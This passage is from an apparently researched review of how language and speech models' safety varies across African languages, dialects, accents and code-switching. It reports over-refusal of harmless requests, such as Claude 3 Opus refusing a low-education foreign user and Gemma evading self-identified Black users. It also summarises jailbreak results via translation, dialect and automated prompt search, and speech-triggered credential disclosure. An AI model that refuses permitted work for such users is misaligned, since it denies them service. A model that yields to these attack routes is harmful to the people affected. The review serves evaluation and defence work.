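| Grok-4.3 | 10.0% | 8.0% | 23.6% | 16.9% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0.0% | 19.3% | 22.2% | 19.8% |
| Average of nine models | 5.8% | 15.3% | 22.5% | 20.1% |

Akinode's team concludes that tests based only on translation underestimate the risk, and the table supports this. Almost every model gave harmful help more often when requests were written locally than when they were translated. This was also true in English, where the increase was larger. The nine models were almost three times as likely to give harmful help in an African language as in English when the requests were translated, but slightly less likely when they were written locally. Relying on translation can therefore make models look too safe in every language and exaggerate the gap between languages.

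Two features of the test complicate this comparison. JailbreakBench has been public since 2024, so developers may have trained their models on its English requests or similar ones, which would make English look unusually safe on the translated set. For the locally written set, the researchers used GPT-5.2 to remove requests that it refused too easily in English before translating the rest, which raises the failure rate in English. On the adapted set, which was not filtered this way, models gave harmful help an average of 17.0% of the time in English and 20.5% in the African languages, a much smaller gap than on the translated set. The adapted requests are also more detailed than the originals, so culture may not be the only thing that makes them harder to refuse.

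Language had a more consistent effect on what the benchmark calls deflections, which are answers that are neither harmful nor refusals. Across all three sets and 16 models, the rate of harmful help was only slightly higher in African languages than in English (17.2% against 15.8%). Refusals fell from 78.1% in English to 62.7% in African languages, and deflections rose from 6.1% to 20.1%. Many deflections are probably safe by accident, but some seem deliberate. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the harmful requests in English, which it understands well. Some of those answers may have steered the user towards something harmless without openly refusing, much as OpenAI asks its models to do in a safe completion.

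Deflections do not account for the results on locally written requests. When only refusals and harmful answers are counted, the nine models gave harmful help 24% of the time in English and 26% in the African languages. On the translated requests, the rates were 6% in English and 17% in the African languages.

Within Africa, the amount of training data seemed to matter among languages written in the Latin alphabet. Models gave the fewest harmful and deflected answers in Swahili and Hausa, and deflected most in Igbo, Chichewa and Yoruba. They deflected much more often in Amharic than in Hausa, although the two languages have about the same amount of training data. This may be because Amharic is written in the Ge'ez script, which models break into many more pieces than Latin text. Models also deflected less when requests mixed English with an African language, which again suggests that comprehension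 was part of the problem. None of the six models compared on these mixed requests gave more harmful answers on average, so better understanding did not automatically make them less safe.

The exact figures are uncertain because the judge, GPT-4.1, had trouble with the same languages as the models. Three native speakers labelled each of 1,500 answers as harmful, refused or deflected. The judge's labels matched their majority label 80% of the time in Swahili but only 61% in Yoruba, 58% in Igbo and 57% in Amharic. Newer judges did only slightly better overall. Zhang's study reports much higher agreement, but it reduced the judge's six-point scores to safe or unsafe, and its human evaluators read the Swahili and Javanese answers through Google Translate. They might not have noticed if the translation lost part of an answer's meaning.

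### Recognising harm and answering well

A model may recognise a harmful request in Yoruba and still fail to write a proper refusal. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested the two abilities separately in ten African languages. The researchers used Grok 3 to generate scenarios set in particular countries, such as disputes between ethnic groups or problems with access to healthcare, and had people from those countries check them. For each scenario, they made two harmless and two harmful requests with the same setting, in English and in a local language.

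When asked only to label requests as safe or unsafe, most of the leading commercial models did well in the African languages, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15 points lower than in English. Naming the kind of harm was much harder, and no model scored above 60% when choosing among ten categories. Separate guard models did worse than general-purpose models at both tasks.

The researchers then had a selection of models answer the requests. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how well they handled safety and for language quality.

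| Model | Safety: English | Safety: African languages | Language quality: English | Language quality: African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 99.0 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 93.3 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 73.5 | 46.8 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 77.4 | 55.1 | 73.8 | 46.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 66.9 | 47.1 | 53.7 | 6.4 |

AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, which is adapted to African languages, was the best open model at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, scoring 90.6% in the African languages. Yet its own answers in those languages scored only 55.1 for safety. The two scales are not directly comparable, but the model already labels most requests correctly, so better recognition of harm alone would not make its answers safe.

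Azime and colleagues call one common failure "incidental non-assistance". It resembles being safe by accident, but also covers answers that are harmless because their language is broken or incomplete. A test that counts harmful answers treats these responses as safe, while the *AFRIGUARD* score penalises them. The same model could therefore look as safe in Yoruba as in English on the first kind of test, but much worse in Yoruba on *AFRIGUARD*. GPT-5.6 Luna's very high score may be inflated, because the model used as the judge belongs to the same family, and judge models sometimes favour models related to them.

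### What is still true of recent models

Unlike GPT-4 in 2023, the strongest recent models rarely give harmful help just because a request has been translated. In *TukaBench*, GPT-5.2 gave harmful help on about 3% of requests translated into African languages, and Claude Opus 4.8 on about 4%. Some open models also do well. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, versions of Qwen and gpt-oss complied with fewer than 1% of translated harmful requests in languages as different as Amharic, Bengali and Danish. Translation still works on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, which gave harmful help on more than half of the translated requests in Yoruba.

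The evidence is weaker for the idea that safety falls steadily as training data becomes scarcer. In the same study, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave in to 11.9% of requests in English and 12.2% in Chinese, but only 0.8% in Estonian and 5.0% in Amharic. Olmo, another open model, gave in to 4.1% in English and 3.9% in Amharic, but 9.5% in Danish and 8.2% in Dutch, neither of which is short of training data by world standards. Some of the low rates may be due to the models understanding the requests poorly, but that cannot explain why Olmo did worse in Dutch than in both English and Amharic.

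A low rate of harmful answers in a low-resource language does not show that a model's safety training works there, because the model may have failed to understand the requests. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared English with Yoruba and with Nigerian Pidgin, a language whose vocabulary comes largely from English. Qwen3 32B gave harmful answers 15 percentage points more often in Pidgin than in English, but 12 points less often in Yoruba, which it understood poorly.

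A model that understands a language poorly may become more dangerous as it learns the language. Grok-3 deflected about 50% of the locally written requests in Amharic, refused 37% and gave harmful help on 13%. Grok-4.3 deflected only 27%. Most of the improvement in understanding led to safer behaviour, with refusals rising to 54%, but harmful help also rose, to 18%.

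## Does writing in a dialect change whether a model refuses?

A request in African American English shares most of its words with the same request in standard English, so a model should usually understand it. If refusals change, misunderstanding is a less likely explanation than it was for Yoruba or Amharic. The dialect's vocabulary and grammar might still disguise a harmful purpose or make a harmless one look suspicious. The dialect also suggests who is writing, and a model might treat that person differently.

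### Judging the writer

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts in African American English and in standard English, and had the models judge the writers' character, employability and criminality without mentioning race. The models associated African American English with negative traits, although they described African Americans more positively when a prompt named the group. This contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. The training had apparently changed what the models wrote about African Americans when the group was named, but not how they responded to the dialect.

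Hofmann's team did not test refusals, and a model that judges a writer harshly does not necessarily refuse that writer more often. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) counted refusals in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, though in models that developers have since replaced. They placed a short user biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus declined to choose an answer 3.6% of the time with no biography, and 10.9% of the time when the biography described a foreigner with little schooling and weak English. Neither trait had this effect alone, as Claude declined 3.0% of the time for an American with little schooling and 3.8% for a highly educated foreigner.

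The questions were harmless, so these were over-refusals. For example, Claude correctly answered without a biography that nuclear bombs release more of their energy as heat than conventional bombs do, but it refused to discuss bombs when the biography described a Russian villager. GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B instead refused slightly less often with a biography like the villager's than with none.

The villager, Alexei, mentions his lack of schooling and writes in broken English ("I speak English but not fancy, yes?"), so either the information or the style could have led Claude to refuse. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also acknowledge that their invented biographies are caricatures, which may exaggerate the effect.

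The three models in the study date from 2023 or 2024, although MIT News presented it in February 2026 as a finding about leading AI models (*AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users*). Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on current models. The closest newer work is *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which gave ten models political questions together with invented user biographies. A stated political ideology moved the models' answers towards the user's side, and had a much larger effect than education, race, gender or age. Because that study is about political opinions, it doesn't show whether a less educated user would still have trouble getting an answer about bombs or biology.

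### Saying who you are and sounding like it

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tried to separate the effects of stated identity and dialect. They tested two open models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B, on 2,219 openings of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Collectivist anarchism could also be seen as". The models had to respond to each opening in one sentence, and the study collected over 24,000 responses in total.

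In three conditions, the user first stated an identity and a job, as in "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". In two others, the user stated neither but wrote the instruction in African American English or in Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore. The control was an instruction in standard English with no stated identity. The Wikipedia fragment was in standard English in every condition.

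Qwen never refused, so all the refusal results come from Gemma. The table shows how often Gemma failed to complete the 2,201 fragments in each condition.

| Condition | Evasions, such as asking for the full prompt | Outright refusals | Share not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English, no stated identity | 95 | 5 | 4.5% |
| Instruction in African American English | 116 | 3 | 5.4% |
| Instruction in Singlish | 16 | 2 | 0.8% |
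| "I'm White" | 440 | 15 | 20.7% |
| "I'm Singaporean" | 408 | 6 | 18.8% |
| "I'm Black" | 630 | 7 | 28.9% |

Haq and Saldías describe a "dialect jailbreak", in which a dialect gets past a model's safeguards and cuts refusals to near zero. They report a 99.88% fall in the odds of refusal. But that figure compares users who stated an identity with users who did not, and the second group includes the plain-English control. Much of the fall therefore has nothing to do with dialect. On the raw counts, going from the White user's prompt to the control cuts the odds by 82%, and both are in plain English. (The raw fall across all conditions is 87%. The published figure is more extreme because it comes from a statistical model that gives each fragment its own baseline rate.)

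African American English did not lower refusals relative to the control, the comparison that isolates dialect. Gemma failed to complete slightly more fragments with the dialect instruction (5.4%) than with the plain one (4.5%).

"Jailbreak" is also the wrong word for what Gemma did, because completing a Wikipedia sentence about anarchism is harmless. Even a large drop in refusals would have meant less over-refusal, not more unsafe compliance. Almost 98% of the responses counted as refusals were evasions, in which Gemma typically asked for the rest of the prompt. Haq and Saldías argue that these are refusals in practice, because the user does not get the sentence, and that a real need for clarification would have been equally common in every condition. This is a good reason to count the evasions as worse service, but it does not show that a safety mechanism produced them, since asking for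 the rest is a natural response to half a sentence. Outright refusals were rare everywhere, with three in African American English and five in plain English.

Singlish did lower the rate by more than chance would explain. But each dialect had only one fixed instruction, so the instruction's wording may matter as much as the dialect. The Singlish instruction specifies a "short sentence answer", whereas the control specifies a "response". The African American English instruction, as printed, contains a garbled phrase ("hit with a me a quick lil'"). Using several instructions per dialect, with closely matched standard English versions, would have reduced this problem.

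The study also concludes that dialect users receive less sanitised answers. An automatic classifier rated how negatively each answer portrayed the people in it, compared with the original Wikipedia text. The difference from White users who also stated no identity was 0.006 for African American English and 0.016 for Singlish, on a scale from −1 to 1. Differences this small are weak evidence about safety, and a negative sentence about a politician's criminal conviction may be accurate.

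Stating an identity has a much clearer effect. When a user said he was White and gave his job, Gemma left 20.7% of his fragments incomplete, about 16 percentage points more than in the control. When the biography said Black instead of White, the increase was about 24 points. Roughly two thirds of that increase also appeared for the White user, so that part may be a reaction to any biography placed before an unrelated fragment. The study could have tested this with a biography that gave only the job. The remaining eight points depend on a single word, and they show that Gemma served users who said they were Black less well. Haq and Saldías point out that an assistant that remembers facts about its users could repeat this treatment in later conversations without the user mentioning race again.

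Like the earlier result for Claude, this one does not extend to every model. Qwen saw the same biographies and completed every fragment.

### Harmful requests in Chinese dialects

Testing whether a dialect makes models more willing to help with harm requires harmful requests. Xu (2026), in *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?*, sent 50 of them to OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner in English, Mandarin, Shanghainese, Cantonese and classical Chinese. Shanghainese and Cantonese have millions of speakers and differ greatly from Mandarin, but AI researchers usually call them dialects. Classical Chinese is an old written form that nobody now speaks.

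Translation alone rarely led to a successful attack. In individual tests, the attack success rate was 0% to 2% in English, 2% to 6% in Mandarin and 0% to 8% in the three other varieties. Across all tests, 5 of 300 attempts succeeded in English, 8 in Mandarin and 9 in the other varieties. The highest rate, 8%, was for classical Chinese on DeepSeek-Reasoner, and the rates for the two living dialects never exceeded 4%.

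When Xu added an automated search for prompts that worked, the success rate rose to between 98% and 100% in all three varieties and in standard Mandarin. In a further test without dialect-specific content, the search also reached 100% in English. With a different judge model, the search's success rate was about 89%, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it was still higher than with plain translation.

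Huang and colleagues (2026) got past safeguards by combining classical Chinese with the same kind of search. Xu's comparison suggests that the search was responsible, rather than the unfamiliar form of language. A high success rate in a dialect is evidence about the dialect only if the same search succeeds less often in the standard variety.

The low rates for plain translation are weaker evidence that dialect makes no difference. Each test had only 50 requests, and 4 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 19%. The score also counts both refusals and answers that missed the point as failed attempts, so the models may not have refused all of those requests. GPT-4o was both one of the two models tested and the main judge. A language model produced the dialect text, which may be closer to Mandarin than what a person from Shanghai would write.

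### Dialect as people write it

Translations and fixed instructions may leave out the dialect features that affect models most. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) instead paired 17,479 real tweets in the dialect with machine translations into standard English. Three native speakers checked a sample of 2,000.

The researchers had six open models label posts in African American English, and their standard English translations, as positive, negative or neutral. A different label for the translation could mean that the model responds to dialect or that the translation changed the meaning. The researchers therefore also translated each post back into African American English and, in one analysis, kept only natural-sounding posts that received the same label after being translated back. Depending on the model, between 13% and 48% of these posts still received a different label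 in standard English.

The "correction" in the title refers to the models' preference for standard English. After a passage in African American English, all six models gave a higher probability to a standard English continuation than to its dialect equivalent. The models differed more when choosing between two continuations. Microsoft's Phi-4 picked standard English 60% of the time, while Gemma-3 picked the dialect 63% of the time. Adjusting the models' internal activations weakened the preference for standard English but did not remove it.

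None of these tests involved refusals. But if a model labels the mood of a post differently because of its dialect, dialect might also affect whether it classifies a request as threatening. The results also give two reasons not to rely on the absence of a dialect effect in Gemma-3-12B. First, the feature of African American English with the strongest effect in all six models was syntax, especially double negatives such as "ain't nobody". Haq and Saldías's instruction contains no double negatives and relies on "I'ma" and on spellings such as "wif". Second, Gemma was the family that handled the dialect best. Its 27-billion-parameter version gave the most consistent labels of the six models, while Llama-3.1-70B gave the least consistent. A request written entirely in natural African American English and sent to Llama could well produce a different result.

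It is hard to predict whether writing in a dialect would make a model refuse more or less often. Earlier research found that filters for harmful posts flag African American English disproportionately often, which suggests that models might also refuse harmless requests in a dialect more often. But Qwen3 32B gave harmful answers more often in Nigerian Pidgin than in English, so a dialect might instead make a model more likely to answer harmful requests.

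### Requests from native writers

The research that comes closest to testing harmful requests in natural dialect is in Arabic. Arabic speakers use Modern Standard Arabic in formal writing but talk, and often type, in regional dialects. In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) put 8,270 harmful requests into Standard Arabic and the Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan dialects, so every dialect request has a Standard Arabic equivalent.

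The tested models were built for Arabic and included Fanar 2, ALLaM 2 and Karnak 1. The safest models in Standard Arabic were mostly also the safest in the dialects. But a model's score in Standard Arabic did not predict whether it would become more or less safe in a dialect, or by how much. Even when a model's average safety changed little, its safety for one kind of harm could fall by more. A developer who tests only in Standard Arabic would therefore probably pick the safest model from a list, but would not know how safe it was for someone typing in Moroccan Arabic.

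The dialect requests in *SalamahBench* are translations, although people typed some of the originals in their own variety of Arabic. Those originals come from AraSafe, an earlier collection of Arabic requests without hand-assigned dialect labels, so Abdelnasser and colleagues converted them to Standard Arabic before translating everything into the five dialects. This made the comparison possible but discarded the original wording. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) uses AraSafe's human-written requests directly and measures refusals of both harmful and harmless ones. Its five models differ from the start in how they balance the two, but without dialect labels, it is hard to tell what part dialect plays.

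In *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write new requests and label each with its variety of Arabic. The full collection has 24,051 requests in Standard Arabic and the Syrian, Egyptian, Algerian, Palestinian and Moroccan dialects. The researchers sent 500 of the harmful requests to seven models. The rate of unsafe answers ranged from 0.2% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-plus to 4.6% for GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. The rate was 0.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.0% for FANAR-v2, which specialises in Arabic.

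These low rates are encouraging, but they don't show whether dialect matters, because Zaghouani and colleagues report one rate per model for all varieties combined. Standard Arabic makes up 48% of the full collection, so if the sample had similar proportions, almost half of the requests were not in dialect. A model could also do much worse in Moroccan Arabic without this being visible in the combined rate. There is some reason to expect such differences. A classifier that the researchers trained to separate safe from unsafe requests scored only 0.85 out of 1 in Moroccan, compared with at least 0.95 in every other variety, although the training set contained more Moroccan requests than Egyptian, Palestinian or Algerian ones.

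The true rates of unsafe answers are probably also higher than measured, because the judge, GPT-5.2, tended to miss answers that a person considered unsafe. It flagged only 60 of the 3,500 answers, and its labels differed from the person's on about 54 of the 242 answers that the person labelled independently.

The studies that measured models' responses to dialect each leave out something different.

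| Study | Source of the dialect text | Harmful requests sent | Harmless requests sent | Results for each dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haq and Saldías | One fixed instruction per dialect | No | Yes | Yes |
| Xu | Machine translation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Abdelnasser and colleagues | Translation from Standard Arabic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zaghouani and colleagues | Native writers | Yes | No | No |

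None of the four studies tested both harmful and harmless requests, so their results can't show whether dialect changes how readily a model refuses requests in general or how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The only study with native writers combines their dialects with Standard Arabic, so it supports the conclusion that recent models rarely help with openly harmful requests in Arabic as a whole, but not that they are equally safe in every dialect. There is no comparable result for harmful requests in African American English.

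For a test called *ReDial*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had speakers of African American English rewrite about 1,200 reasoning problems in their own dialect, which produced matched pairs with natural wording. Dialect speakers could rewrite harmful and harmless requests in the same way.

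## Does it matter that a request is spoken, or in what accent?

Accents, unlike dialects, can be tested only with audio, and spoken input may itself affect safety, whatever the speaker's accent. There is fairly good evidence that leading commercial models refuse openly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text, while several open models are less safe when requests are spoken. The evidence on accents is much weaker because most of it comes from synthetic voices.

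### Real voices in five languages

For *RedVox*, Savoldi and colleagues found 52 researchers at seven institutions who were willing to record themselves, in English, French, Italian, Spanish or German, asking for help with a crime. Only half agreed to let the team publish their recordings, so the main results cover 26 voices, including only three in Spanish and three in French. The ranking of the models was still almost the same on the full collection.

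The requests concern either harmful acts, such as crimes and self-harm, or stereotypes, and each has four versions. In the spoken version, a volunteer reads the harmful or stereotyping part aloud and a typed message adds a question. For example, the recording might be "The wealthy like to show off their richness" and the typed message "Why is this?" In the other three versions, the whole request is typed and comes with a recording of silence, ambient noise or babble. The overall results average all four versions, so in about three quarters of cases the harmful or stereotyping part is typed, not spoken.

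| Model | Unsafe | Controversial | Safe by accident | Understood and discouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime-2 | 1.1% | 3.2% | 9.9% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1% | 13.2% | 0.3% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 3.4% | 7.5% | 1.3% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 4 (4B) | 5.4% | 12.4% | 2.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10.9% | 13.6% | 3.5% | 72.0% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 16.1% | 16.8% | 4.8% | 62.3% |
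| Voxtral | 21.9% | 18.4% | 0.8% | 58.9% |

The choice of model mattered far more than any other factor. With the other factors held equal, the odds of an unsafe or controversial answer were about 30 times higher for Voxtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, than for GPT-realtime-2. Switching from English to Spanish roughly doubled the odds.

On average, 5.1% of answers were unsafe in English and 10.0% in the other four languages. Voxtral's rate reached 28% in Spanish and French, about 15 points above its rate in English, while GPT-realtime-2 stayed below 3% in every language. Open models can therefore be less safe in a language even when it has plenty of training data, as these four do. The evidence is weakest for German, where the difference from English was not statistically significant once the analysis allowed for differences between requests and speakers.

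The true unsafe rates are probably higher than reported. In a check of 250 answers, the judge, GPT-5.5, identified only 57% of those that human annotators considered unsafe, and usually labelled the rest controversial. Overall, the annotators labelled about one and a half times as many answers unsafe as the judge did. The ratio was the same in English, so this undercounting probably doesn't explain the gap between languages, though 50 answers per language is a small sample.

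About 9.9% of GPT-realtime-2's answers were safe only because it misunderstood the request. Speech makes up a quarter of the test, so if all of these misunderstandings occurred on spoken requests, the model misunderstood about 40% of them. That is an upper limit, since the model may have misread some typed requests too. The rate of accidentally safe answers was about 16% in German, compared with 8% to 9% in the other languages.

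Developers' documentation would seldom alert a buyer to such differences. *RedVox* reviewed the documentation of 38 models and found safety results beyond English for only three: SeaLLMs-Audio, the English and Korean model Raon Speech, and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal. Phi-4-Multimodal's results cover the most languages, eight, but are based on unpublished data. The model still had the second-highest unsafe rate in *RedVox*, so publishing a multilingual safety test does not guarantee that a model is safe.

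### From typing to speaking

Most of the open models gave unsafe and controversial answers more often when a recording accompanied the typed request, and more often still when a person spoke the harmful part. Adding silence or noise to a request without changing its wording raised Voxtral's rate of such answers by up to 20 percentage points.

Savoldi and colleagues' estimates across all eight models imply that if a spoken request has a 20% chance of getting an unsafe or controversial answer, the same request has about a 14% chance when typed with a silent recording attached, and about a 9% chance when typed alone. Silent recordings weakened refusals slightly more than recordings of noise, so a recording did not have to distract the model from the request to have this effect.

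The difference between silence and speech is harder to interpret. A typed request is all in one place, but a spoken one in this test is split between a recording and a typed instruction, and "Why is this?" is harmless without the recording. The model may have failed to combine the two parts rather than become less cautious about speech. Sending the same two parts as separate typed messages would help distinguish these explanations. *RedVox* has no version in which the user speaks the whole request, because the team expected more misunderstandings if the instruction was spoken too.

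Wang and colleagues used fully spoken requests in *VoxSafeBench*, with synthetic voices. GPT-4o-Audio and all the open models refused more than 91% of openly harmful requests, and refusals were about as common in speech as in text. Gemini-3-Pro refused more often in speech. This conflicts with *RedVox* less than it seems to, because the models that clearly became less safe there, such as Voxtral and Phi-4-Multimodal, are not in *VoxSafeBench*. Qwen3-Omni, which is in both tests, became less safe in *RedVox* with only one kind of audio, and the two Gemini models in *RedVox* did not become significantly less safe with any kind.

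A model can keep refusing spoken requests for help with crimes and still become more likely to disclose credentials. When users asked Gemini-3-Pro to repeat, format or save credentials such as account numbers and API keys, it disclosed them in 23.9% of cases when the request was in text and 77.7% when it was in clean speech. Gemini-3-Flash also disclosed more in speech than in text, but the open models disclosed slightly less.

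The choice of measure can exaggerate the effect of speech on safety. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) sent 520 harmful requests to ten models, most of which are now out of date. They conclude that most of the models were less safe in speech than in text. A judge considered a larger share of answers unsafe in speech for six models, and a slightly smaller share for the other four. For one open model, SALMONN 7B, the share of answers without a standard refusal phrase rose from 19.8% in text to 87.0% in speech, but the share judged unsafe rose only from 23.7% to 28.1%. Most of the missing refusals had been replaced by harmless answers, probably because the model had not understood the request.

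### Mixing languages in speech

Many bilingual people switch languages within a sentence, especially when they talk. In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) tested whether this code-switching affects refusals in nine speech models. They translated 100 harmful requests and 100 similar harmless ones from English into French, German, Italian and Spanish, then mixed the languages in pairs. Native speakers checked the text and the synthetic recordings.

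The table gives averages across models. The refusal rates for harmless requests are the remainder after subtracting the other two categories. As in *TukaBench*, deflections are neither refusals nor real answers.

| Requests | Language | Refused | Answered | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | One language | 81.5% | 16.4% | 2.0% |
| Harmful | Two languages other than English | 69.8% | 20.9% | 9.3% |
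| Harmless | One language | 24.5% | 70.9% | 4.6% |
| Harmless | Two languages other than English | 27.6% | 55.7% | 16.7% |

The test includes harmless requests, so we can estimate both separation (d′) and threshold (c). Excluding deflections, d′ falls from 1.62 to 1.17 when speakers mix two languages other than English, while c barely changes (−0.16 and −0.15). On average, the models became worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than more willing to help with everything. These figures are rough because they come from averages over nine very different models.

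Partial misunderstanding might help explain the rise in unsafe compliance. A model might follow the topic of a request but miss the words that reveal its purpose, and the rise in deflections of harmless requests shows that the models understood less of the mixed speech overall. Ceccatelli and colleagues rule out misunderstanding because a model that does not understand a request cannot give relevant harmful help, but their argument applies only to complete misunderstanding.

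The comparison also exaggerates the effect of mixing languages. The single-language average includes English, which was usually the safest, while the mixtures in the table contain no English, so some of the difference may come from the missing English rather than from the switching. When speakers mixed English with another language, unsafe compliance was 17.0%, hardly more than in a single language. A fairer test would compare each mixture with the average of its two languages spoken separately.

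Individual models varied widely. Unsafe compliance rose from 6.8% to 16.8% for GPT-4o and from 2.7% to 7.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in mixtures without English, but fell from 24.8% to 10.7% for SALMONN 13B. Voxtral complied with almost half of the harmful requests whether or not the languages were mixed. It also gave more unsafe answers than any other model in *RedVox*, so its poor results are not limited to synthetic voices.

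### Detecting a cue and acting on it

Speech models often ignore what a voice reveals about the speaker, even when they can detect it. Besides the questions in a child's voice, *VoxSafeBench* includes questions in slurred speech, such as how to start a car and drive away. Wang and colleagues played the same recordings again and asked the models about the voice, to find out whether they could detect these cues.

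| Model | Child's voice: identified | Child's voice: acted on | Slurred speech: identified | Slurred speech: acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 83.1% | 39.5% | 92.5% | 76.1% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 87.4% | 49.3% | 90.0% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 90.0% | 0.5% | 61.2% | 12.6% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 57.5% | 0.0% | 92.8% | 2.7% |
| Kimi-Audio | 1.3% | 0.3% | 72.4% | 1.4% |

Kimi-Audio did not detect that the speaker was a child. Qwen3-Omni nearly always did, but still answered as if an adult had asked. When a written note stated that the speaker was a child, Gemini-3-Pro took this into account in 85.0% of its answers, up from 39.5% without the note, so it could usually respond appropriately when given this information. With angry speakers, however, it responded cautiously to only 32.0% of questions about dangerous tools, even when a written note stated that the speaker was agitated.

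Ignoring the sound can also cause over-refusal. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) combined sentences that seem harmful by themselves with background sounds that make them harmless, such as a sports match or an emergency response. The 12 models tested refused 17.8% to 66.2% of these clips. All refused less often when also given a written description of the background, which again suggests that they had made too little use of the sound.

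A low refusal rate on this test is not always a good sign. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 66.2% of the clips and Qwen2-Audio only 17.8%, although the published scores imply that each refused about 83% of the same sentences without the background. Qwen2-Audio may have understood that the setting was harmless, or the background may have kept it from making out the words. Adding an irrelevant background to the harmful sentences would show which explanation is right.

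Yang and colleagues also varied the speaker's speed, emotion and gender. They found no pattern that held across models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused more when speech was faster, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Omni refused less. Gemini's refusal rate ranged only from 65.8% to 68.5% across emotions. The differences by gender were larger for some models. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of the harmless clips in a male voice and 41.8% in a female voice. MiMo-V2-Omni refused 48.1% and 41.7%, respectively.

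Results for harmful requests are just as mixed. Feng and colleagues had a synthetic voice read each request in six emotional tones, and no emotion was the most dangerous for every model. MiniCPM-o 2.6 gave unsafe answers to 3.3% of requests in a neutral voice and 8.0% in an angry one, while SALMONN 7B was less safe with the neutral voice. The researchers also conclude that moderate emotion often poses the greatest risk, but this was true for five of the ten models, and they tested intensity only on the emotion that had produced each model's worst result.

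With the real voices in *RedVox*, outcomes differed significantly between men and women for two of the eight models. Phi-4-Multimodal gave worse answers to women, and GPT-realtime-2 gave worse answers to men. The GPT-realtime-2 result may reflect language more than gender, because nine of the ten German speakers were men and the model misunderstood German most often.

### Accents and refusals

The largest reported effects of accent come from synthetic speech. *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2025) reports an average unsafe rate of 2.54% with voices trained on accented English and 11.42% with foreign-language voices reading English.

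This difference suggests that the voice software is at least partly responsible. A voice trained only on Japanese may produce sounds in English that no Japanese speaker would make. The voices trained on accented English are probably closer to how people talk, and their unsafe rate was almost the same as for American English (2.02%). The five models tested are now old, but it is still hard to tell an accent from a fault in the synthetic voice.

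In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang and colleagues checked their synthetic voices by having three adults record some of the same scripts. Average results on four safety and privacy tests changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, which is reassuring for cues like emotion, but the check did not cover accents. Two listeners could tell the synthetic accents apart more than 90% of the time, but this does not show that the accents were realistic.

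A strong enough accent could also affect refusals by making words hard to recognise. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) found little sign of this problem when they tested models on spoken multiple-choice questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 82.0% correctly in an American male voice, 81.0% in a British one and 80.0% in an Indian one. Reversing the order of the answer options often made a bigger difference. But these accents were also synthetic, and software that speaks clearly in every accent may hide the difficulties real speakers have in being understood.

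*RedVox* offers the most direct evidence from real voices. Savoldi and colleagues compared the models' answers to five native and 13 non-native speakers of English, using the full collection rather than the published half. They rated each answer, from best to worst, as safe, safe by accident, controversial or unsafe.

The study found a statistically significant bias in six of the eight models, but its size was negligible in three of them, small in Gemma 4 and Voxtral, and medium in GPT-realtime-2. The three models with a negligible bias are counted both in the appendix, which reports a significant bias in six models, and in the main text, which reports that the bias was negligible or not significant in five.

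The measure of size, r, has a simple meaning. Take one answer to a non-native speaker and one to a native speaker at random. Then

r = P(non-native answer is worse) − P(non-native answer is better).

For most of the models r was below 0.1, but for GPT-realtime-2 it was 0.346. The answer to the non-native speaker must therefore have been worse in at least 34.6% of such pairs, so at least that share of the answers to non-native speakers fell short of the best category. Most of the answers that fell short were harmless replies to something the speaker had not asked. GPT-realtime-2 apparently had trouble understanding non-native speakers, rather than being more willing to help them do harm.

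The comparison has several weaknesses. There were about as many English recordings as English requests, so it appears that native and non-native speakers mostly read different requests, and one group may have had harder ones. The significance tests also compare individual answers, although the recordings came from only 18 people. One speaker with a poor microphone could cause many bad answers, which could be mistaken for an effect of accent. On the other hand, the non-native speakers were all researchers proficient in English, and people with stronger accents might fare worse.

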